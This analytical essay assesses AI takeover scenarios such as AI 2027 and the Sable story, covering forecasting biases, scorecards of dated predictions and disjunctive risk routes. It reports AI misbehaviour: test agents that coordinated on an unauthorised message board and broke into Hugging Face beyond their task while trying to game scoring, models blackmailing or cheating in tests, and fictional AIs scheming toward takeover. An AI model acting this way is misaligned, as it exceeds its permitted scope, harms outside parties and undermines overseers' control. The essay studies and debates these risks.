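One way to counter a vivid story is to imagine several others. Consultants were selling businesses exercises of this kind as a cure for overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the approach on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had them work through many possible futures for Canada, which was then at risk of breaking up, and for the Japanese economy.

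The economist Bryan Caplan summarizes what happened in *Mind Wide Open*. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. Once the experts had thought through how Quebec might leave, the Maritime provinces might stay with Ontario, or Alberta might seek closer ties with the United States, they rated each of these as more likely, but didn't lower their other estimates enough to compensate. The exercise also made them less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that didn't happen.

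The scenarios most misled the subject specialists whom Tetlock called foxes, meaning experts who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes normally forecast better than hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, but here the hedgehogs were misled less because they dismissed the odd scenarios.

This is awkward for anyone who, like Kokotajlo, hopes to correct *AI 2027* by publishing more scenarios. More scenarios would show readers a wider range of futures, but readers might then overrate the probability of each one. A simple check is to list all the possibilities, including "something else", and make their probabilities add up to 100%. If an expert's probabilities added up to 158%, scaling them all down in proportion would cut a 30% estimate to about 19%.

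There is some evidence that people can learn to do this. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned some forecasters to about 45 minutes of training in using scenarios. They were taught to consider more futures, but not to let probabilities add up to more than 100%, invent incoherent scenarios or predict too much change. Over the first year of the tournament, they did better than people with no training. People trained in probability, who learned to look for similar past cases and average several estimates, did better still. Among those working alone, the average error score in the middle weeks of a question was 0.40 with no training, 0.40 with scenario training and 0.36 with probability training (lower is better). Using scenarios was therefore not harmful in itself, but using past frequencies helped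 more.

### Yudkowsky's case against fictional evidence

*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), which Yudkowsky wrote eighteen years before the Sable story appeared, is one of the best-known arguments against using stories to think about AI. When he tried to introduce people to the subject, they often asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. In the essay, he explains why he considers this a mistake even if nobody believes the films.

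Yudkowsky starts from the fact that a plot can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can give one outcome 30% and another 45%, but a novelist has to decide what happens, even when the characters don't know. He shows this with a parody in which a space explorer called Bob Merkelthud has a 30% probability of carrying a titanium sword, 20% an iron crowbar and 45% a black discus, and may be someone else called Susan.

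He also objects that a plot draws attention to one possibility out of an enormous number without any evidence for choosing it. He measures evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities left. If it takes 100 bits to single out a claim, the first 98 narrow the possibilities to four, and the last two identify the right one. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to find those four candidates. Someone who opens the discussion by asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped that step. Even a careful answer of "probably not" treats the capsules as one of a few serious options.

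*The Terminator* also leads people to think about armies of robots and who would win, instead of asking how many kinds of mind an AI could have. Yudkowsky notices that people cite the film as a historical example even though they don't believe it happened. He caught himself making a similar mistake when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to show that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

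He does allow a novel some weight. Vinge chose to write the character that way, and the choice may reflect what Vinge expected, so it is worth about as much as his opinion. By this standard, *AI 2027* deserves more weight than *The Terminator*, because its writers were trying to predict and published their reasons. But it deserves that weight as the judgment of a few informed people, and the number of scenes they wrote doesn't add to it.

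In *Burdensome Details*, another essay from the same year, Yudkowsky applies the Polish experiment to futurists. He warns that they could write detailed future histories that sound far more plausible than they should, and that readers could accept a whole set of unsupported claims because it has a few strong ones at its center.

### Futures that would make bad films

In a 2002 essay on the ways humanity might die out, Nick Bostrom described a related problem that he called good-story bias. He argued that people think too much about futures that would make good plots and neglect the rest. He pointed out that films rarely show humankind suddenly going extinct, with no warning and nobody to take its place. This may be much more likely than human heroes beating an army of robots, but nobody would enjoy watching it. He suggested that when a scenario feels realistic, people should ask whether it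 seems so only because they know it from films and novels, and that they should treat dull scenarios as more likely than they instinctively seem.

The Omega tale has what an editor would want. A handful of clever people share a dangerous secret, their plan has an ingenious answer to every obstacle, and the reader knows the secret too. Sable, unusually, has no heroes and everyone dies, but it still has a single villain with a goal, a plan, and a moment of decision. A future in which ten thousand companies each hand a little more of their work to software has none of these elements. It could be more likely than either story and still attract far fewer readers.

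Tversky and Kahneman also noticed that people who use scenarios to judge probability tend to overrate the chance that a careful plan will succeed, which takes one sequence of likely steps. They tend to underrate the chance that it will fail, which can happen in many ways that are each unlikely. A covert takeover story follows a careful plan from the planner's side. The plan might fail because the lawyer talks, the auditor is stubborn, or a data centre catches fire, but a writer who included all of these would lose the thread of the story.

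### Does the Sable story pass Yudkowsky's own test?

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that the Sable story is only one possible route and that their case rests on the book's arguments. This answers part of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2007, because admitting that real events would go differently at least states the uncertainty that the plot leaves out. The order of the book also helps, because the reader meets the argument before the story. Yudkowsky's 2007 complaint was mainly about people who began with a film and never got to an argument.

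The warnings also answer the complaint about picking out one possibility, if the arguments establish the ending. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing without being able to predict a single move. If humanity's position against a superintelligence is similar, Sable's particular moves don't need 98 bits of evidence, because other moves would lead to the same ending. The story depends on this comparison, though, and some readers may doubt it.

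Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that a film's effect on your judgment is hard to undo even with deliberate effort, and he asked why anyone would "invite the vampire into your house". A warning does little to meet this objection, because a reader who finishes the book will probably remember the virus and the cancers better than the sentence that called them an example. They will probably also remember the idea of one AI with one secret plan better than the warning, and that idea may be the wrong thing to watch for. Yudkowsky could reply that people already have *The Terminator* in their heads and that a better story can replace a worse one. This is a sensible reason to publish the story, but in 2007 he would have wanted people to have no film in their heads at all.

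### Many roads to the same place

People who worry about AI have a good answer to critics who apply the conjunction rule to the Sable story. Multiplying the probabilities of its steps may give a tiny number, but that is the chance of that particular story. The chance of losing control to AI by any route is at least that high and could be much higher.

People easily overlook routes to an outcome. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, with a branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram gave that branch about 8% of the probability. Others saw a version that left out several of the main causes, which then belonged under "all other problems". That branch's share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. People who have read one takeover story may similarly think they have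 dealt with the danger once they have found a hole in the plot.

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) maps routes to catastrophe as a series of steps, each of which could happen in any of several ways. An AI could get free by escaping, or its owners could release it because it earns them money, because competitors have released theirs, or because they wrongly believe it is safe. It could gain power through a sudden jump in ability, or many systems could gain it together over years. An AI could also be dangerous without being able to take over the world. It might cause a global catastrophe by hacking or with a biological weapon even if it wasn't sure of winning. Proving that sudden jumps are impossible would still leave Sotala's other routes open.

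Some of the routes need no secret plan. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a world that gets very good at pursuing whatever it can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's stated satisfaction than to help them live well. At first the measures are close enough to what people want, but as AI systems take over more decisions, companies report profits that no longer mean much, police statistics improve while people become less safe, and regulators rely on systems with the same fault. People may notice that something is wrong, but by then they can't understand or run the economy without these systems. Christiano also describes a more violent version, in which some systems learn to seek influence because it helped them do well in training, and then all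 stop cooperating at once during a war or another crisis.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes an open handover that could happen even if every AI system did roughly what its owner asked. It argues that governments and companies serve people because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, and people who are needed can bargain. Once AI does the work and fights the wars, and its owners pay the taxes, people have less power to bargain. This already happens in a mild form in some states that live on oil revenue, because a ruler who doesn't depend on taxes has less reason to listen to taxpayers. The paper adds that the changes reinforce each other. Companies with fewer workers have more reason to lobby for rules that suit machines, and a government that depends on those companies has less reason to refuse. No single decision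 hands over control, so there may be no moment when people see what is happening and object.

A sceptic can answer that people in this future would have excellent advisers. If the AI systems are loyal, voters could ask them, while their votes still count, where this is heading and how to stop it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think competition would make it hard to act on the advice, because a country or company that kept people in charge would fall behind. That is plausible, but countries do sometimes agree to limits that require some sacrifice, so the claim needs more evidence than a description of the incentives.

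The Omega tale is hardly relevant to these routes, in which nobody hides anything, no AI breaks out, and no team has a large lead. Showing that Mechanical Turk was too small to fund Prometheus doesn't make Christiano's future any less likely.

### A shared premise sets a ceiling

The many-routes reply can go wrong too. If there are ten independent routes to a takeover, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so ten weak cases seem to add up to a strong one.

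But suppose that all ten routes depend on the same premise, for example that developers fail to notice that their most capable systems are misaligned. If this premise has a 30% chance of being true, and each route has its 5% chance only when it is true, the total is 0.30 × 40%, or about 12%. Twenty routes would raise it to about 19%. A thousand would bring it very close to 30%, but it can never be higher, because none of the routes is possible in the other 70% of cases.

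After enough stories about a misaligned AI, a reader therefore learns very little from one more, and would learn more from a good argument about the premise. Raising the premise's probability from 30% to 60% would double the total for ten routes to 24%, and showing that the premise is false would reduce the total to zero.

Routes that don't need the premise are the exception, which is why open handover matters to the argument. Gradual disempowerment could happen with systems that are loyal to their owners. If it had an independent 10% chance, adding it to the ten routes would raise the total from 12% to about 21%. All eleven routes still share other premises, above all that AI will become able to do nearly everything people do, and these still limit the total, though at a higher level.

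Long lists also make people more prone to the mistake Tetlock's experts made. A reader who has just gone through ten vivid routes will probably assign each one too high a probability, and adding up those probabilities compounds the error. Real routes also aren't fully independent, because good monitoring of AI systems would block several at once and a careless industry would leave several open.

### Multiplying too many cautious guesses

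Sceptics can misuse the arithmetic as easily as believers. In what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, someone breaks an event into many stages, gives each a modest probability to sound cautious, multiplies them, and gets a number close to zero. With enough stages, this method can make almost anything look unlikely.

His favourite example comes from the American forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave him about a 50% chance at each, which comes to 0.5^6, or roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen, but the method was flawed because a candidate who has survived the first four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be well above 50%. A 90% chance at each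 stage would have given him a 53% chance of winning the nomination.

Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake for several reasons. They forget to imagine that the earlier stages have happened, so they don't update their view of the later ones. They are reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 95% or 99%, even when these are justified. They also list the stages of one route and leave out the ways around each obstacle. All three can affect estimates of the risk of AI takeover. Joe Carlsmith's estimate, for example, multiplies six conditional probabilities, and critics have argued that this makes it too low.

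In the eight-step story, a small change in the probability given to each step greatly changes the total. The whole story has a 17% chance if each step is given 80%, 43% at 90%, and 66% at 95%. Few people could explain why they would choose 80% over 90% for a step such as "the company doesn't notice", yet that choice changes the answer by a factor of two and a half. Someone who does this calculation should also estimate the probability of the whole story directly, using the past cases that seem most similar, and look for the reason if the two estimates are far apart. The step probabilities could have been too low, or the story could have been more persuasive than it should have been.

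## How have dated AI scenarios fared against events?

Once the dates in a scenario have passed, readers can check it against what happened instead of estimating how likely it is. Daniel Kokotajlo posted one dated scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021 and published another, *AI 2027*, with colleagues in April 2025.

### How to score a story

Checking a scenario against events starts with listing the claims that have a date and could be shown to be false. Many of the claims in *AI 2027* fail this test. For example, in August 2027 "the President is troubled", and no record is likely to settle whether he was. *AI 2027* also predicted that by mid-2025 the best AI model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, which is much easier to check.

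Precise claims should earn more credit than vague ones, because vague claims are easier to get right. *AI 2027* describes the AI agents of 2025 as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, which someone could probably have defended however 2025 had turned out. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says that writers who avoid taking positions are more likely to be right, but that specific guesses are worth working through even if each one is unlikely. Sceptics can be vague too. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a blogger who thinks *AI 2027* is far off predicts that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027, but he and Kokotajlo could easily disagree about whether something scary has already happened.

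A scenario's score should also be compared with that of a forecast that takes no skill, such as assuming that nothing changes or that a trend continues. The SWE-bench record stood at 72% when the team made its prediction, and the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points, while the team's forecast missed by 10.5.

Finally, who grades a scenario matters. Its writers know what they meant by an ambiguous sentence, but they want to have been right. Outsiders have less at stake but are more likely to misread the claim.

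### The 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario for 2022 to 2026, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. AI Futures Project credits it with correctly predicting models that reason in writing before they answer, greater use of computing for each answer, sweeping American controls on AI chip exports, and training runs that cost $100 million.

In his introduction to *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen.

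The first two are errors of timing because both events came sooner than he expected. The third is more serious because propaganda was a large part of his picture of the 2020s, in which the internet splits into territories, each with its own censorship.

Simple extrapolation would have produced some of the correct predictions. The cost of training the largest models had been rising quickly, so anyone who continued the trend would have expected $100 million runs before long. The prediction of chip controls deserves more credit, because no trend in 2021 pointed to them.

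### The forecasts that people forget

Readers know about the 2021 scenario because it did well. Suppose 100 people each write a scenario with five claims, each with a 50% chance of coming true. Even if none of the writers has any skill, about three will get all five claims right, and people will pay attention to what those three write next.

*2025 in AI predictions* is useful because it collects failed predictions as well as successful ones. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of that year his company would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as an algorithm that proves theorems as competently as he does. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous mathematics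 problems, during 2025. The collection grades Musk's claim as mostly false and the other two as false, although one failure doesn't show that McLau's 60% was wrong.

Longer forecasts have had mixed results as well. *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its major predictions and rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. The grader also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to skew the grades later.

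*AI 2027* is a better test of Kokotajlo's forecasting skill than the 2021 scenario, because people began tracking its predictions before anyone knew the results. If its predictions turn out wrong, people will notice, because so many have read it.

### What happens in *AI 2027*

In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, Agent-1 is speeding up the company's progress on algorithms by 50%. China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and steals Agent-2 in February 2027. In March OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which codes better than the best human programmer. By September its successor, Agent-4, is making a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week, but it is misaligned and willing to scheme against the company. The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether OpenBrain races ahead or slows down.

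### The team's first grades

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, it compared the real pace of progress with the pace in the story, so a score of 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland puts overall progress at roughly 65% of the story's pace and says most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

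OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story. The SWE-bench score rose by only about a fifth of the expected amount. Faulty tests may partly explain the shortfall. OpenAI later reported that at least 59% of the 138 problems it audited had tests that rejected correct solutions.

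In AI 2027, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it, but the team now thinks the leading American company was at most two months ahead. This miss affects the plot because the story depends on one company pulling away, which is harder in a race this close.

The 65% figure depends on how the team averaged its results. Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team prefers not to do this because seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power and would dominate the result.

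The result for time horizons also depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of coding task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon for 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the team's forecasting model, which is the better guide to what the team believed. Against the graph that the team published in April 2025, which contained an error but was what readers saw, the pace was only 0.66 times the forecast.

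The lowest score, 17%, is for how much AI speeds up research on software. In a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts, the team explains that the score is low mostly because they have lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. They had therefore misjudged AI's effect at the time as well as its future effect.

A pace score also treats a wrong prediction as a late one, so a story whose events never happen can keep a low but respectable score for years. The team's method does check whether the world is moving in a different direction, but this check relies on judgment and can't be expressed as a percentage.

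### What outsiders found

Outside assessments are broadly similar. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found progress about one month behind the story in September 2025, and noted that these early predictions were the easiest to verify. Several were also easy to make. For example, the team admits that its description of how companies train models was already true when it published.

The largest independent effort is the *AI 2027 tracker* (2026), run by someone in Hamburg who has no connection with the AI 2027 team. It follows 53 predictions and rates 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 are "emerging" and 9 can't yet be tested. The predictions rated confirmed, ahead or on track make up 51% of the total, but 87% of the 31 with a clear verdict. Both figures are correct, so supporters and critics could each cite the one they prefer. The tracker's creator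 says it is meant partly to create a sense of urgency about AI safety, so its independence from the team doesn't make it neutral.

According to the tracker, most predictions about what AI can do are running late, while several about security risks came true early. In the story, an AI becomes nearly as good as the best human hackers in early 2027. About a year before then, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own.

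Forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied the team's models before publication and predicted slower progress, because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. The scenario seemed far-fetched to them, but a year later one of them wrote that many of its specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality (FutureSearch, 2026). The forecaster's earlier doubts make this assessment stronger evidence than praise from people who had agreed with the team all along.

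Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that survey participants also overestimated 2025 benchmark scores. They predicted 88% on SWE-bench by the end of the year, when the actual figure was 81%, but they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at the eighteen months to October 2026 and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. The *AI 2027* team overestimated the speed of progress in 2025, but many of the people who found its story absurd made larger errors in the other direction.

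### How the team's dates have moved

The team moved its forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to faster growth in time horizons and to how impressive the newest coding agents were.

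In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace *AI 2027* had predicted. Part of the increase may come from dropping the older predictions, including the SWE-bench one that had gone so badly. The project graded the story's account of mid-2026 as a miss because China doesn't appear to have merged its AI projects, though the story was about right that Chinese models would be roughly six months behind. The team's biggest numerical error was about public attention to AI, although it suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this. As in 2021, the weakest predictions were about politics and society.

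In the latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the story. They base this on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and on METR's guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029.

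The five-month lead is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In the story, AI already makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, and algorithms account for about half of all progress, so the overall speed-up is about 1.25 times. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times, which would put reality more than half a year behind the story. METR's estimate also covers only one company.

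Long-term forecasts often depend on one number like this. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's review of an older forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. That error was enough to throw off the whole estimate.

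Other evidence points towards slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. He found that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems can complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than in *AI 2027*. Naam and METR could both be right, because AI may speed up research by doing many short tasks well. But the superhuman coder in the story also needs to handle very long projects, and Naam's data suggest that this ability is developing more slowly than in the story.

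In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He thinks the evidence had been visible for months and that people are now correcting for having ignored it. He reports that Kokotajlo had put the chance of acceleration this fast at only about 4%. Updating a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but moving a median by years in both directions within eighteen months suggests that none of these dates is very secure. The original story may turn out closer to the truth than the more cautious forecasts its writers replaced it with.

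### Marcus's criticisms

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, considers the story effective fiction but poor forecasting. He complains that the team described one future in detail without saying how likely its steps were. As an illustration, he supposes that the story requires eight independent events and gives each a 5% chance, which he thinks is generous. The chance of all eight is then 0.05^8, or about one in 26 billion.

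Marcus's calculation is an extreme case of the multiple-stage fallacy, since an AI that can do all of a company's coding makes faster research much more likely. But his broader complaint is fair. The team did publish an appendix, which Marcus calls thoughtful, with probabilities for when a superhuman coder would arrive. He points out that its forecasters allowed for dates beyond 2050 and that only one was even 50% confident of 2027. The story gives no comparable probabilities for the theft, the nationalisation or Agent-4's disloyalty, which determine its ending.

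Marcus also criticises the team for ignoring the field's record of broken promises. In 2012 people heard that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017, and in 2023 that chatbots would stop making things up within months. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that makes phone calls for users, which still hadn't fully materialised when Marcus wrote. AI forecasts should take this history into account. But Marcus chose these examples because they failed, which is the selection problem in reverse, and Todd's review shows that underestimates have been more common lately.

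Marcus doubted that AI would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. The team's own grading mostly supports this, since AI was helping a lot with coding but less with the rest of the work. He also expected such agents to remain in a demonstration phase for years. By early February 2026, nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion. Marcus was right that the story's deadline was too early, but the delay seems to have been much shorter than he expected.

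### A plot without accidents

The plot of AI 2027 can seem too smooth. Its first two years mostly continue existing trends, and the main surprises come from the characters' plans, such as China's theft of OpenBrain's model. The stock market rises by 30% in 2026, no recession cuts off OpenBrain's funding, and no earthquake damages the factories that make its chips. OpenBrain never stops training a model that year, but OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after a security incident.

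The writers never claimed to have foreseen such shocks. They compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go, and say progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. This is a reasonable answer, but it allows for a very wide range of futures, and the only one readers can easily remember is the one in the story.

In August 2026 the team changed how it handles shocks, and it now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. This makes the forecasts clearer but harder to score. If a superhuman AI researcher doesn't arrive in 2027 and companies have paused several times, the team and its critics will have to argue about how much of the delay the pauses caused. It would help if the team said now how much time it would subtract for a pause of a given length.

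### Can these stories fit any evidence?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue, more fundamentally, that Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none that anyone could test on earlier systems. The three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI.

Barnett and colleagues' best example is how the book treats existing chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares say a model's friendliness reveals little, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. But when a model blackmails someone in a test, cheats at coding or praises Hitler, they say their theory predicts this. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. It's possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

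Yudkowsky and Soares can defend treating friendly and hostile behaviour differently as evidence of a model's aims. A company trains its model to be friendly, so the model would probably act friendly whatever its aims were. The company doesn't train it to blackmail people, so blackmail is more informative. This defence only partly succeeds. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviour, which a model could have learned from human writing, so they don't show that it has the alien aims the book describes.

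Yudkowsky had addressed a similar charge in a 2024 essay, *"Empiricism!" as Anti-Epistemology*. In it, a salesman for a Ponzi scheme tells doubters to trust the evidence, since every investor so far has received the promised money. Yudkowsky argues that past results predict future ones only if the same causes will still be at work. That is true, so people who expect future AI to stay friendly also need a theory. But investors can inspect a Ponzi scheme's accounts before it collapses, and Barnett and colleagues are asking Yudkowsky and Soares for something comparable that people could inspect now.

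One can test the charge by listing what each story rules out.

| Story | What it rules out | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Chinese AI companies still working separately after mid-2026 | The prediction appears to have failed |
| *AI 2027* | The leading company still needing people to write code after March 2027 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027* | AI systems still reasoning in readable English when they automate research | Open |
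| Sable | A weaker AI breaking out first, where everyone can see it | Something close to this happened in July 2026 |
| Sable | People noticing the danger in time and stopping it | Not yet tested |
| The book's main argument | A superintelligence, built with present methods, that leaves people alive | Nobody can check without building one |

Some of the predictions in *AI 2027* have already failed, so it clearly doesn't fit every possible outcome. It also names an observation that would weaken its case for disaster. If the first AI systems to automate research still think in mostly honest English, it says, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". But it has no comparable test for Agent-4's hidden aims. As another comment on the team's grades points out, people have so far claimed that AIs are "aligned" but have not measured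 it.

The Sable story also rules out several things, but its writers stand by only the ending, so errors elsewhere in the story don't count against their claim. In principle, somebody could prove them wrong about the ending by building a superintelligence and surviving. Their claim is therefore falsifiable, but if it is true, nobody will be alive to confirm it. Barnett and colleagues' criticism is too strong if it means that no evidence could ever count against the book, but fair if it means that the book gives readers very little to check before a superintelligence is built.

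### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Between July 11 and 13, agents in that test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI and METR published reports on the incident in August.

The attack resembles the takeover stories in that the agents found one another and worked together. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Copies of the AI do the same in the Sable story, and in *AI 2027* the many copies of Agent-4 act as a single organisation.

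The agents also went well beyond their task. OpenAI had asked them to hack, so the hacking itself isn't surprising, but Hugging Face was a real company outside the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. This fits *AI 2027* quite well, because training in that story mainly rewards success at tasks.

But unlike Sable and the owners of Prometheus, the agents had no apparent plan to gain power or money. They didn't stay hidden for long, either. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and by July 20 OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible.

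Both sides of the argument about falsifiability can cite the incident as support. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that the agents pursued something nobody had asked for. Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most plausible dangers were those with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend). They also expect people to notice such problems while AI is still weak enough to correct. OpenAI did notice this problem, but only after its agents had attacked another company.

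Future incidents could better show which view is right. If developers keep correcting these faults and break-ins become rarer and smaller as models improve, Barnett and colleagues will look more credible. If agents begin to keep their access after a test ends, gather computing power they don't need for the task, or behave well only when someone is watching, the Sable story will look more plausible. Both sides could say now how many such incidents they expect by the end of 2027.

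## What do these stories do to readers, markets and AI systems?

A takeover story can affect events even if it turns out to be wrong. Readers may worry more, investors may sell shares, and officials may decide that their country has to develop AI faster than its rivals. AI companies train their models on text from the internet, which includes thousands of stories about hostile AI, so a story may also influence the AI systems trained on it.

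### Absorbed readers

In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock reported some of the best-known experiments on how stories persuade. They gave students "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. The students then rated how absorbed they had been, for example whether they could picture the scenes and whether their minds had wandered. The more absorbed students agreed more with ideas the story suggested, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. They also marked fewer passages when asked to find anything that seemed false. It made little difference whether the students thought they were reading journalism or fiction.

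Some of these students may have found the story gripping because they already feared psychiatric patients. Experiments avoid this problem by comparing people who are given a story with people who aren't. In 2016 Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined the results of many such experiments and found an average effect on beliefs of about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers differ. At that size, the average reader holds the story's view more strongly than almost two-thirds of the people who haven't read it.

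That effect is modest. But if readers respond to fiction much as they do to journalism, as Green and Brock's result suggests, labeling an AI story a scenario may do little to limit its influence.

### Killer robots and doomsday headlines

Fiction about AI doesn't seem to influence everyone. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards. In their summary for Good Authority, they report that answering the film questions first had no significant effect on people's views, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first.

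The films may have shaped the fans' views, but people who already distrust technology may also watch more films about it going wrong. The effect of question order is better evidence, since viewing habits can't explain it. But it appeared only in a small part of the sample, where chance results are more common.

Some critics of takeover stories worry more about distraction than fear. They think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none.

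The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline significant after correcting for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment didn't reproduce it. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

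So a few headlines don't seem to distract the public. Journalists, politicians and funders might still be distracted, because they have to choose which subjects to spend time and money on, and these experiments didn't test that. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the stories in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books make AI risk easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may be somewhere else. Bostrom makes much the same point in his warning about good-story bias.

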